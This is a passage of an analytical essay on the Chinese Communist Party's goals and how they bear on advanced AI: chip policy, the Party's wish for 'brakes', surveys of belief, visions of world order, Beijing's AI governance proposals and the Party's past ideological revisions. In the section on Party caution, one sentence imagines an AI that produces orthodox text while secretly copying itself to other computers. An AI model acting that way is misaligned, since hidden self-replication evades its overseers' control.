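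All three accounts can explain some reluctance. Self-reliance is part of the doctrine, a country that buys its rival's chips is vulnerable, and rulers may suspect that foreign hardware is spying on them. The way Beijing rationed the chips is better evidence of its motive. CNA reports that Beijing approved H200s for training models, where the Chinese alternatives are weakest, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference, which means running existing models. If officials had mainly feared powerful AI, they would have had more reason to restrict training than inference, because training creates more capable models. They did the reverse, which suggests that they wanted both better models and a domestic chip industry and were trading one against the other. Analysts consulted by Coco Feng for *Game-changer?* (2026) also saw the July decision as a temporary way round the training bottleneck,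 with self-sufficiency still the aim.

National power therefore best explains the H200 policy. Like the growth figures in the five-year plan, the policy also suggests that the leaders do not expect AGI soon. If they did, and thought whoever built it first would dominate the rest, they would be unlikely to leave 600,000 useful chips in a warehouse.

### Would a Party that fears for its power be careful with AI?

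Shih thinks the Party's concern for its own power will make it cautious about AI. In Patel's interview, he says the Party often makes bad policy because it protects its power even when its survival is not in danger. It might refuse a sensible reform that made scientists more independent or weakened its control over the banks, even if refusing meant a few years of slower growth. On AI, he cites a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology and is one of the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee. As Shih summarizes it, Ding said China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing where the brakes were.

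Shih expects the government to station people in agencies and companies who can stop an AI system if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek can already do this, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. He is inferring this from how the Party treats other companies and does not claim to have seen the arrangement at DeepSeek.

Patel objects that officials responded to DeepSeek's success with enthusiasm, and companies rushed to adopt its models. Shih agrees that the government will invest heavily in AI but sees no contradiction, because a driver can want both a fast car and good brakes. As an example of an emergency, he imagines an AI that spreads material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors can delete it. Officials who watch for forbidden content would notice that quickly, but they might not notice an AI that produced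 orthodox text while copying itself to other computers. Controls built for censorship would help with such an AI only if someone knew when to use them.

The argument also depends on who makes decisions. Shih describes a system in which Xi's remarks after a meeting become policy and few colleagues dare to disagree. But Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, told the Center for Humane Technology that Americans' biggest misconception about China and AI is that Xi personally dictates what happens. Most decisions involve details that he and other senior officials never see. Company managers and middle-ranking officials make those decisions, and they have their own worries about revenue and promotion. A leader's fear of losing control affects a laboratory's work only if the people there have reason to act on it.

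Lampton argues in the roundtable that no regime can have as much one-man rule, innovation and stability as it wants all at once. Until now, innovation has required scientists with some independence. An obedient AI that did the research itself would remove part of this conflict, so leaders concerned with power would have a strong reason to build one. That concern could make the Party eager for AI it can control, while keeping it careful about any it can't.

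### What members, officials and the public believe

Around 2008, Kerry Brown, a British scholar of China, asked the head of the Marxism-Leninism department at a provincial academy over a drink whether he really believed in Marxism-Leninism. The man froze, said "Well", and never finished the sentence. Brown tells the story in the roundtable by Lampton and colleagues and concludes that what China's leaders really believe is "neither here nor there", because their political fortunes depend on the ideas they publish. That is reasonable as long as leaders need followers who take those ideas seriously. If AI made leaders less dependent on followers, the leaders' private beliefs would matter more.

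Officials may follow orders whatever they believe. Jessica Teets, who surveys local officials, reports in the same roundtable that their safest strategy is to do nothing until they get an order and then overdo it. When Beijing enforced environmental rules from 2016, some officials closed whole industries, including companies that were investing in cleaner production. Bruce Dickson found in *Who Wants to Be a Communist?* (2014) that career benefits attract many young people to the Party, and that members are more likely than others to donate time, money and blood to public causes. They may do so out of conviction or because the Party expects it of them.

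Researchers know more about educated people outside the leadership. In *China's Ideological Spectrum* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu studied about 170,000 responses to an online questionnaire with fifty political, economic and social statements. People who favoured authoritarian rule also tended to favour nationalism, state intervention in the economy and traditional values, a mixture close to Xi's. Those who favoured democracy tended to like markets and be less nationalistic, and they were more common among richer and better-educated respondents and in more developed provinces. These links were loose, so many people held views from both sides. The respondents were volunteers who had found the website, so the study can't show how many Chinese people hold each view, and they answered early in Xi's rule.

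Schooling seems to have some effect on political views. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks in different years, so students of nearly the same age had studied different books. Davide Cantoni and colleagues compared these students in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), a survey of about 2,000 students at Peking University. Students who had used the new books had a better opinion of China's political system and less faith in free markets, as the government had intended.

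Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) found a different effect in a survey of more than a thousand students at one Chinese university. Students with more exposure to ideological education were no more satisfied with the political system, but they were more likely to think the government strong and less willing to join in dissent. Huang argues that a government demonstrates its power by making millions of people sit through dull classes. In a later experiment, he found that crude propaganda can lower people's opinion of the government while still discouraging protest. The two effects are compatible, because a well-written textbook might persuade students even if a tedious one only intimidates them.

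All these answers come from people who know that criticism can be dangerous. Researchers can estimate how much this affects the results with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as support for the Party. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell which people they are. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, found that more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but the list experiment put support between 50 and 70 per cent.

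The true figure could be lower still, because some people won't trust the list either. It could also be somewhat higher, since respondents miscount and the method has wide margins of error. Chinese researchers need approval to ask sensitive questions, so nobody can simply survey senior officials on whether they believe in communism. People can also support the Party without believing its doctrine, for example because they like the high-speed trains, even if they have never read anything by Xi.

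### From present leaders to later ones

Even a correct account of Xi's motives might not apply to the people who hold power when transformative AI arrives. Chiu and colleagues note that the Party has no established process for an orderly change of leader. If Xi died in office, the outcome might depend on who controlled the army and the security services at the time.

The desire to hold power is probably the motive most likely to carry over, because the system selects for it. Shih says in Patel's interview that Xi, as an official in Fujian province in the late 1980s and early 1990s, spent an unusual amount of time with military officers, built them a dormitory and joined an anti-aircraft regiment. Some of those officers were generals by the time he became leader decades later. Someone with no interest in power would not have done this, and would probably not have become leader. But the selection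 is imperfect. Mikhail Gorbachev also rose through a Leninist party, then loosened its control until the Soviet Union collapsed. Xi blames that collapse on Gorbachev's weakness and has tried hard to prevent the same thing from happening in China.

The Party's doctrine may outlast Xi's personal programme. The historian Alice Miller argues in the collection edited by Chiu and colleagues that Xi's emphasis on economic development and Party discipline goes back through Deng to the 1956 Party congress. In that respect he resembles his predecessors more than his reputation suggests. His successors will have studied the same texts and will probably use the same vocabulary, but they may interpret it differently, as Deng did with Mao's.

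AI could also change how leaders rise. Xi needed support from generals and provincial allies, as well as a record in government, and the years he spent building these gave colleagues time to judge him. A ruler with an obedient AI could choose an heir without consulting anyone, including one who might never have had to win allies.

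## What place would the rest of the world have?

Most of the people a Chinese lead in AI would affect are not Chinese. The Party officially offers them "a community with a shared future for mankind". Some Chinese thinkers offer a more ambitious idea, *tianxia*, an old word for the whole world under one order. Either could give other peoples a say in decisions and the ability to refuse them, or only a comfortable place in an order led from Beijing.

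### A community of governments

Hu Jintao used the phrase "community with a shared future" in his 2012 congress report, and Xi made it the centre of his foreign policy. The Party wrote it into its constitution in 2017. In a speech at the United Nations in Geneva that January, Xi said the community would have lasting peace, security for all, shared prosperity, openness between civilizations and a clean environment. Hardly any government would object to those goals, but they leave open who would decide when members disagree.

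On paper, countries decide as equals in the "community with a shared future for mankind" that China proposes. Beijing bases this community on the UN Charter, sovereignty and non-interference, and in its 2023 Global Civilization Initiative it asked countries not to impose their values or models on others. This gives the government of Laos the same formal standing as China's. It does much less for a citizen of Laos, because non-interference protects governments from outside criticism of how they treat their own people.

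Beijing also builds much of the community through separate agreements, which it had reached with 17 neighbouring countries by April 2025. Each small country deals with China alone, where it has little weight, instead of voting alongside others. But Beijing has not tried to replace the UN with these agreements. *What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) points out that Xi's Global Governance Initiative of September 2025 explicitly preserves the UN-based system. Countries have never been fully equal in that system, since China, like the United States, has a permanent veto.

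### All under heaven

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, revived the idea of tianxia ("all under heaven") in *The Tianxia System* (2005) and developed it in *All under Heaven* (2021 in English). His model is the Zhou dynasty, which began around 1046 BC when a small people defeated the much larger Shang state. The Zhou could not hold its territory by force, so their kings let many lords govern their own domains and kept order among them. Zhao takes from this the principle that the world should be one political unit with "no outside", in which no people counts as foreign or as an enemy. He thinks sovereign states can't solve worldwide problems, because each puts its own interest first, and he wants a world institution above them.

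Zhao also proposes a rule for sharing gains, which he calls Confucian improvement. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. Under Zhao's stricter rule, one side may gain only if the other gains too. If AI made China richer by 100 and left Vietnam where it was, that would be a Pareto improvement, but it would fail Zhao's test. It would pass if Vietnam gained just 1. The rule guarantees everybody some share of the benefits, but the share may be tiny, and it doesn't give Vietnam a vote on later decisions.

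According to Zhao, a new tianxia would belong to the whole world rather than to China. William Callahan, a political scientist, doubted this in *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008), partly because Zhao trusted an elite to discern what people want better than elections could. The historian Ge Zhaoguang objects that the tianxia of Chinese history was a hierarchy with a centre and a periphery, which rulers often maintained by force. Another historian, Xu Jilin, proposes a "new tianxia" without a centre or hierarchy. That would give other peoples real standing, but would keep little of the historical model. Zhao's system would include everyone, and he leaves it unclear what would happen to people who did not want to be part of it.

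Some foreign analysts see a similar hierarchy in official policy. *China's Strategic Vision*, from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, describes a vision of global primacy and "Celestial Empire 2.0". But tianxia is not Party doctrine. Xi likes to quote old sayings about the world as one family, while his diplomats defend the state sovereignty that Zhao wants to move beyond. The Party has a practical reason to defend sovereignty, since the principle of non-interference protects it from stronger countries. If AI made China too strong for anyone to interfere with, the Party would lose that reason, and it would then matter whether it had any other reason to value other countries' sovereignty.

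### What Kang, Wong and Chan found

In *What Does China Want?* (*International Security*, 2025), the political scientists Kang, Wong and Chan make the fullest recent case that China's aims are modest. They used computer-assisted text analysis on 12,000 articles from *Qiushi* and *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, and on hundreds of speeches by Xi and other senior officials. They concentrated on three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power, more concerned with its own stability than with the outside world, and that its aims are clear, long-standing and limited. In their view, it cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade.

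In a companion article in *Foreign Affairs*, Kang and colleagues report that *People's Daily* had used the phrase about the rising East in only 32 articles. In the 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi mentioned the United States, the main theme was cooperation. They also read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers closely and found no wish to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

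They also cite China's record on territory. The Qing empire covered 13 million square kilometres at its height and China today covers about 9.4 million, but Beijing does not claim the land lost to Russia, Mongolia and others. In the 1960s it gave North Korea the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby, and it signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. The claim to Taiwan is much older than the island's chip factories, so they don't see it as a sign that China's territorial ambitions are growing. The three restate their case in *China’s ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, published in Pearls and Irritations, which calls Taiwan "not the first in a list of targets".

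One of their examples is wrong. They write that Xi's 2021 speech on the Party's centenary left out global ambition and mentioned foreign policy only to oppose aggression, but in it he also told the Party to keep working towards a community with a shared future. Xi also set out the mid-century aim of a China that "leads the world" in his own congress report. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state's international broadcaster, reported that terms such as "global leader" are largely absent from the authoritative sources. That may be true as a count, but an aim in a congress report matters even if the newspapers seldom repeat it.

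### What Doshi found

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, read many of the same kinds of text and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The long game*, Doshi (2021) argues that China has pursued three successive strategies to displace American order, first in Asia and then globally. He relied on leaders' collected works, memoirs and records of internal foreign-policy meetings, then checked whether China's military, political and economic conduct had changed when the texts did.

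In Rush Doshi's account, the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse convinced the Party between 1989 and 1991 that the United States was both very strong and a threat. It responded by blunting American power. The navy, for instance, bought submarines, mines and missiles that could keep American ships away, and put off building aircraft carriers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Beijing thought the gap in power had narrowed and began building its own order in Asia, with carriers, new banks and infrastructure loans. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"* praises Doshi for showing that no other government followed America's troubles after 2008 as closely as Beijing did. From about 2016, with Brexit and Donald Trump's election, the strategy became global.

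Doshi's most important evidence for a world with AGI is that later Chinese leaders explained Deng's advice to avoid the limelight by the balance of power at the time. If China was modest because it was weak, we should expect it to become less modest as it gets stronger, and AI could make it much stronger. But a frightened government that wanted to be left alone might make the same military purchases, in the same order, as one that wanted supremacy. Submarines that keep American ships out of Asia, for example, can serve either goal.

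### The replies

*Correspondence*, by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), contains four letters to *International Security* about the 2025 article and a reply from its authors. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting words misses crucial evidence, because Beijing usually attacks the United States by euphemism. A search for "the United States" will therefore find the polite speeches and miss many of the hostile ones. China's 2025 white paper on national security, for example, accuses "some countries" of tariff, trade and technology wars without naming any, as quoted in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (Scobell and He, 2026). Kewalramani (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, noted how rare it was for Xi to accuse the United States openly, as he did in March 2023 when he spoke of "all-round containment".

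Another letter in the Doshi and colleagues exchange argues that Beijing takes more risks as its power grows, even if its goals have stayed the same. Denny Roy, of the East-West Center in Honolulu, makes the same point in Asia Times. He argues that a fallen empire starts with enormous claims and so has little need for new ones. He thinks the real change under Xi is that China enforces its old claims harder, with bases on artificial islands and more military pressure on Taiwan.

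Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, makes the simplest objection, that the article shows "what China says it wants". Kang and his co-authors had already replied that this is at least what the Party wants its own people to believe. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post that defends them, adds that a story taught to 1.4 billion people constrains leaders, who face consequences if they visibly contradict it. This argument has some merit, but the Party controls the schools and the press, and it has changed its story before. For example, Chinese schoolbooks once taught friendship with the Soviet Union.

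A reader's comment under the same post raises the hardest problem, which is that rising powers seldom announce that they want to dominate anyone. Imperial Japan spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West. Twelve thousand articles are weak evidence of limited aims if an expansionist China would print them too. Suppose a China with limited aims would talk about peace with a probability of 95 per cent, and an expansionist China with a probability of 80 per cent. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should, after hearing the peaceful talk, put the chance of limited aims at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent.

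The same test applies to people who fear China. In *We want to know what China wants* (Pearls and Irritations), Minran Liu of the University of Queensland observes that arms, anger at American deployments and even fear of containment can all be read as signs of ambition. A frightened country would show all of them too. Liu also suggests that Beijing may not yet know what it will want, which is plausible for a situation nobody has been in.

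Scobell and He take a position between the two camps. They find Beijing "remarkably parochial" and usually reactive, driven by fear that Washington wants to break up China and end Party rule, with no detailed plan for world domination. They still consider the challenge serious. When the Trump administration raised tariffs to 125 per cent in April 2025, it expected Beijing to give in. China's leaders instead retaliated, at considerable cost to China's economy, because yielding would have looked weak at home.

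This account fits the evidence best, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a government that looks inward can still define its security to include much of the world. Kewalramani quotes a Party explanation of national security that covers AI, the deep sea, the polar regions and overseas interests, and says the list keeps expanding. Roy gives examples of domestic worries leading to action abroad. Mao entered the Korean War partly because he feared for his new regime, and Beijing punished Australian exporters after their government asked for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19.

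### Conquest, imitation and permanence

People who say China must not lead in AI often treat three separate fears as one. The first is that Beijing would conquer other countries or control their governments. The second is that its success would lead other countries to copy its system. The third is that nobody could ever remove the Party from power. These outcomes would harm different people, and assessing each one requires different evidence.

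The case against fearing Chinese conquest rests mainly on China's record. China has fought no full-scale war since 1979. It has one acknowledged military base abroad, in Djibouti, plus a joint support centre at a Cambodian port, and its only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea. By outside estimates, it spends about 1.7 per cent of its output on its armed forces, half the American share. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Henry Kissinger argued in *On China* (2011) that Americans feel obliged to spread their values, while China does not try to convert anyone.

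Kang and his co-authors say China is no existential threat to countries it doesn't already claim. Roy points out that this is little comfort to the Taiwanese. Beijing calls Taiwan an internal matter, but some 23 million people there elect their own government, and China reserves the right to take the island by force.

China has also fought its neighbours. It sent troops into Korea in 1950, fought India in 1962 and the Soviet Union in 1969, and invaded Vietnam in 1979. It invaded Vietnam to punish it for overthrowing a Chinese ally in Cambodia, and left within about a month. These wars suggest a willingness to use force to change how a neighbour behaves, but not a desire for land. Under Mao, China also tried to spread its beliefs abroad by arming and training revolutionaries in Burma, Cambodia and several African countries. Deng wound most of this down when he wanted trade and investment.

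The reply that matters most for AI is that China's restraint may only reflect weakness. In 1895 the United States had a small army and had seldom fought far from its own continent, but three years later it defeated Spain and took the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico. Even China's record of compromise partly supports this worry. In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), M. Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China had offered compromises in 17 of them, usually when the regime faced trouble at home and needed peace on its borders. If AI ended that trouble, China would lose this motive to compromise.

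Given this history, China seems unlikely to conquer distant countries, though it could. It is easier to imagine China controlling other countries without conquering them. Roy expects "Finlandization", in which China's neighbours keep their governments and elections but Beijing can veto policies it dislikes. The term comes from the way Finland avoided offending Moscow during the Cold War. Monitoring and pressuring a dozen governments now takes many diplomats, spies and hackers, but a country with a large lead in AI could automate much of their work.

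Other countries could copy China's political system without being coerced. Kang and colleagues stress that the Party calls its system "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and does not offer it as a general model. But in 2017 Xi said that China's path gave other countries a new option for developing quickly while staying independent. If a one-party state with advanced AI became the richest country in the world, other rulers would copy it without any encouragement from Beijing, and their citizens might have no say. The system's appeal would still depend on its results. Many new states copied Soviet planning in the 1950s and 1960s, and most gave it up when the results disappointed them.

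The fear that AGI could make the Party's rule permanent would apply even if China had no foreign ambitions, because it concerns who can remove the Party. The people with the most to lose are Chinese. Outsiders who cite this fear as a reason to win the AGI race ought to say what they would do if they won. If they would use their lead to overthrow the Party, Beijing's fear of Washington is well founded.

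### Beijing's proposals for AI

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published a plan called *Winning the Race*. Beijing wants countries to share computing infrastructure and open-source models, agree on safety standards and ways to test for risks, and help developing countries build their own AI. It wants the United Nations to be the main forum. In a 2023 initiative, it had already asked that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system.

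Poorer countries have good reasons to like this, because few of them can train advanced models or buy enough chips. China also benefits, because American export controls are the kind of barrier the proposals oppose, and countries that build on Chinese models will be slow to switch. But the plan is not binding. It gives foreigners access to AI and a place in discussions, but no power to stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model they consider dangerous. American policy gives them no such power over American laboratories either.

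Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. Other members' standing would depend on its voting rules, which Li did not set out. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing in 2016, is a precedent. China has about 26 per cent of the votes there, and the most important decisions need 75 per cent. The other members can outvote China on ordinary business but can't change the bank's basic rules without its consent. The United States has the same kind of veto at the World Bank. An AI organization like this would give other countries more standing than a set of bilateral agreements would, but less than China would have.

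Beijing also negotiates about AI directly with Washington. Officials held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). By the American account, both sides accepted that name, but the Chinese statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

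The difference in names may mean little, or it may mean Beijing is less ready than Washington to treat superintelligence as something that could arrive soon. A channel between the two governments most likely to build dangerous systems is useful to everyone, since the effects of an accident in one country could spread to the rest. But it excludes about 190 governments, including all those Beijing has promised an equal voice.

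## Has the Party ever revised its values, and what may not be revised?

The Party's long-term goals are less useful for forecasting if the Party might change them. It has reversed its position on some major issues. In November 1966, Red Guards wrecked the tomb of Confucius with encouragement from Beijing, but in 2022 the Party wrote into its constitution that Xi's doctrine combines Marxism with traditional culture. Private employers were class enemies under Mao, but by 2002 they could join the Party. These changes don't necessarily mean that the Party has reconsidered its ultimate goals.

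### Four kinds of change

A change in means keeps the same goal, as when a government that wants more grain lets families farm their own plots. A change in ranking affects which goal takes priority when two conflict, as when the same government closes a steel mill to clean the air. A change in ends adds or drops something the government wants for its own sake. A change in who may decide gives more or fewer people a say in the other three.

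| Date | What changed | How the Party did it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Practice replaced Mao's word as the official test of truth | Newspaper articles, then a conference of senior officials | Means: how to tell whether a policy is right |
| 1981 | An official verdict on Mao's errors | A Central Committee resolution | Means; it also confirmed that development ranked above class struggle |
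| 1987 | The primary stage of socialism | A congress report | Means and timing |
| 1992 | The "socialist market economy" | Deng's speeches, then a congress | Means |
| 2001–2002 | Entrepreneurs could join the Party | A speech by Jiang Zemin, then a congress | Who may take part, within limits |
| 2017 | A new "principal contradiction" | A congress | Ranking of ends |
| 2021–2023 | Marxism joined with traditional culture | Speeches by Xi and a congress | Where the Party looks for values; possibly ends |

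Parts of this table are debatable, because the Party can turn an end into a means by declaring it one. Under Mao, most Party members would have said that central planning was part of socialism itself. On a tour of southern China in early 1992, Deng said that planning and markets were just ways of running an economy, and that autumn the Party congress adopted the market. Officially, the Party's ends had not changed, but anyone who had valued planning for its own sake had lost something.

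Admitting entrepreneurs was harder to present in this way. The Party had barred them in 1989, and when Jiang proposed in July 2001 to let them in, two Marxist journals accused him of betraying the working class. The authorities closed both. The congress changed the rules the next year, and the Party now accepts applicants from "any other social strata" as well as workers, farmers, soldiers and intellectuals. Entrepreneurs could now join the organization that governs China, but as ordinary members they had little influence on its decisions.

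"Principal contradiction" is Mao's term for the conflict in society that matters most at a given time, and it determines what officials should work on first. In 2012 the Communist Party of China saw it as a conflict between people's "material and cultural needs" and low production. Since 2017 the Party has placed it between people's needs for "a better life" and "unbalanced and inadequate development". Xi explained that people increasingly wanted fairness, security, a clean environment, democracy and the rule of law. The change gave an official who had earned promotion by building factories a reason to care about the river next to them, but the Party kept the right to define a better life.

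The Party's turn to tradition comes closest to giving it a new source of goals. The Party had promised to carry forward traditional culture in earlier constitutions, but in 2017 it still said Xi's doctrine came from "integrating theory with practice". In 2022 it said that the doctrine combined Marxism with "fine traditional culture", and in June 2023 Xi called this combination another emancipation of the mind, borrowing a slogan from 1978. Chinese tradition includes ideas that could unsettle the Party, such as Mencius's view that people who removed a tyrant did nothing wrong. But the outstanding features of Chinese civilization that Xi listed in his 2023 speech were continuity, innovation, unity, inclusiveness and peace. The Party also still promises to guard against "feudal ideas", the label it used to apply to Confucius.

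### The debate of 1978

The 1978 debate is the Party's favourite example of its own open-mindedness. Mao died in September 1976, and a month later his successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested the radicals known as the Gang of Four. In February 1977 the main Party newspapers promised in an editorial to defend whatever policies Mao had decided on and follow whatever instructions he had given. Critics later called this the "two whatevers". The promise was awkward in practice because thousands of officials whose disgrace Mao had approved now wanted their names cleared.

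Teiwes and Sun (2023), in *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980*, reconstruct what happened next from interviews, memoirs and internal documents. The debate began with teachers at the Central Party School, which the reform-minded official Hu Yaobang was running. The school's guidelines for writing Party history gave two tests of a correct line, practice and Mao's thought as a whole. Sun Changjiang, one of the teachers, objected that Mao's thought also had to pass the test of practice, which left practice as the only test. His superior, Wu Jiang, told him to write an article about it. Meanwhile Hu Fuming, a little-known philosophy teacher in Nanjing, had sent a similar piece to Guangming Daily, a newspaper for intellectuals. A mutual acquaintance told the newspaper's editor about Sun Changjiang's draft, and the editor arranged to combine the two.

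*Practice Is the Sole Criterion of Truth*, published in Guangming Daily on 11 May 1978, argued that only results can show whether a theory is true. A theory can't prove itself, any more than a plaintiff's indictment can. The article pointed out that Marx and Engels had corrected the *Communist Manifesto* in later prefaces and notes. For example, the *Manifesto* had said that all history is the history of class struggle, and Engels limited this claim to written history after new research on early societies. Yet the article also said that there could be "no wavering" on the basic principles of Marxism. It considered these principles already proven by practice, and did not describe any result that would count against them.

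People's Daily reprinted the article on 12 May. That night its former editor, Wu Lengxi, telephoned the current one and told him that the article was "very bad, very bad" and was chopping down Mao's banner. He asked how people could carry out the Party's present line if they had to wait 23 years for practice to prove it. Five days later Wang Dongxing, a Party vice-chairman in charge of propaganda who had once run Mao's bodyguard, ordered officials to publish no more articles like it. He wanted to know "which Center" the views represented. Under this pressure, Hu Yaobang suggested waiting three months before printing a sequel.

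On 2 June Deng told a military conference that the Party must seek truth from facts, and supporters of the article took this as encouragement. Teiwes and Sun doubt that Deng meant it as an endorsement, since he had paid the article little attention and was annoyed mainly about a quarrel over slogans. Wang had no authority over the army's newspaper, so Luo Ruiqing, a senior general, had it prepare a longer article from Wu Jiang's draft. Luo telephoned its editor almost daily and asked for more quotations from Mao. The article came out on 24 June, and People's Daily carried it on its front page the same day. Opposition continued, but people were much less afraid to speak.

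A conference of senior officials settled the matter that November and December. It took up the theoretical dispute only after clearing a number of disgraced leaders, which mattered most to many of those present. In *Speech at the Closing Session of the Central Committee Work Conference*, Hua (1978) accepted the main responsibility for the "two whatevers" and wished he had not proposed them. He also reported that the top leaders thought the debate was good but wanted newspapers to be careful, because "one step out of line would turn truth into falsehood".

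According to the usual account, Deng used the article to defeat Hua. Teiwes and Sun argue that the top leaders hardly noticed it at first, and that Hua never tried to suppress the debate. They cite a document showing that the leadership agreed to Deng's return a month before the editorial that was supposedly meant to block it. Many of their other sources are unnamed Party historians, so readers can't check them. In both accounts, the article succeeded because powerful people wanted what it made possible. A good argument gave them a respectable reason to act, but the article also needed the support of a general who controlled a newspaper.

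### What practice can test

The principle of 1978 works well for judging means. If communes produce less grain than family farms, practice has shown that communes are a bad way to grow grain. But practice can't show in the same way how much grain is worth giving up for equality, because people who agree about the harvest may still disagree about that.

The American philosopher John Dewey, who lectured in China from 1919 to 1921, would have objected to such a sharp division. He thought that people learn what their ends are worth by living with the consequences of pursuing them. Someone who has seen what it takes to enforce equality may come to want less of it, or a different kind. The Mao years probably affected many Party members this way. But people can learn this way only if they can say that the end itself disappointed them, and the Party soon put limits on saying so.

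In January 1979 Hu Yaobang opened a theory conference meant to resolve the remaining differences. According to the 8964 Museum, an online museum about the 1989 protests, he told participants to "break into all forbidden areas". Some then began criticizing the political system as well as Mao's policies. On 30 March Deng responded with the Four Cardinal Principles. Su Shaozhi, a liberal theorist who was there, complained that Deng had now "whatevered" Mao himself.

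### The verdict on Mao

By 1980 the Party needed an official account of how Mao had led it into the Cultural Revolution. According to an editor's note to Deng's *Remarks On Successive Drafts* (1981), Deng and Hu Yaobang presided over the drafting, and Hu Qiaomu, Mao's former secretary, led the drafting group. Deng commented on the text repeatedly between March 1980 and June 1981, and about 4,000 officials discussed a draft. Some of them wanted a much harsher judgment, but Deng refused to give up Mao Zedong Thought.

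The Central Committee of the Communist Party of China adopted the *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of Our Party* on 27 June 1981. The resolution blamed Mao for the Cultural Revolution, which it called the worst setback since 1949, but ranked his achievements above his errors. It also separated Mao from Mao Zedong Thought, which it treated as the collective wisdom of the Party. By this reasoning, the doctrine had been right all along, and Mao was personally responsible for the mistakes. This allowed readers to accept that Mao had done terrible harm without concluding that one-party rule had made it possible.

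*Negotiating History* (Suettinger, 2017) describes the resolution as leaders manipulating history to strengthen their own position. It did serve Deng, who was pushing Hua aside at the time. Teiwes and Sun say that it falsely accused Hua of obstructing the return of veteran officials and suppressing the debate on truth, claims the Party has since quietly dropped. Still, few ruling parties have blamed their founder for a national disaster in a public document. The resolution was self-serving, but it was also a real correction, and it gave the Party a basis for abandoning policies that had ruined millions of lives.

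Deng was open about also wanting to unify the Party's thinking, which mattered to him at least as much as accuracy. In a remark that China Daily (2026) reprinted, he said that the experience of mistakes was as valuable as that of success because drawing on both would bring this unity. China Daily (2021) records that forty years later, in its third resolution on history, the Party called the two earlier ones "a facts-based review".

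### What successive constitutions added and dropped

The Party's constitution changes at most congresses, so comparing versions is a fairly easy way to see what it has added to its goals.

| Subject | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country to build | "Prosperous, strong, democratic, culturally advanced and harmonious" | "Beautiful" added | Unchanged |
| Poverty | "Gradually eliminate" it | Unchanged | No longer listed |
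| Role of markets in allocating resources | "Basic" | "Decisive" | Unchanged |
| Security | No general instruction to pair it with development | The same | "Promote development while ensuring security" |
| Four Cardinal Principles | The foundation for building the country | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Final goal | Communism | Communism | Communism |

The Party had added "harmonious" earlier, in 2007, under Hu Jintao. Both additions followed years of public complaint. The police counted 87,000 protests and other disturbances in 2005, and Beijing's smog made news around the world in January 2013. So the Party can take up a concern that ordinary people already have, even though they can't vote for it. It may also have wanted to keep these complaints from turning into opposition. Clean air has since become a goal that officials can lose their jobs for missing.

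The Party dropped the elimination of poverty from the list because it had announced that the goal was met, not because it had changed its mind. The added words were also easy to combine with the older ones, since nobody had to give up prosperity or strength to want harmony. The new instruction about security affects the ranking of goals more, because it requires officials to consider what growth might endanger.

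In 2022 the Party also committed itself to "humanity's shared values of peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy, and freedom". A liberal could endorse that list, but the Party had already instructed its members to reject "universal values", which also include democracy and freedom.

### What is closed to question

The Four Cardinal Principles require the Party to keep to the socialist path, the people's democratic dictatorship, its own leadership, and Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. The Party has interpreted most of them flexibly. Deng's 1979 version called for a "dictatorship of the proletariat", which the Party later softened to "people's democratic dictatorship". The Party now treats stock exchanges and billionaires as compatible with the socialist path, and Confucian ideas as compatible with Marxism. Only the principle of Party leadership has become stricter, through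 clauses the Party added in 2017 and 2022. Members may argue, within limits, about what socialism means, but not about whether the Party should lead.

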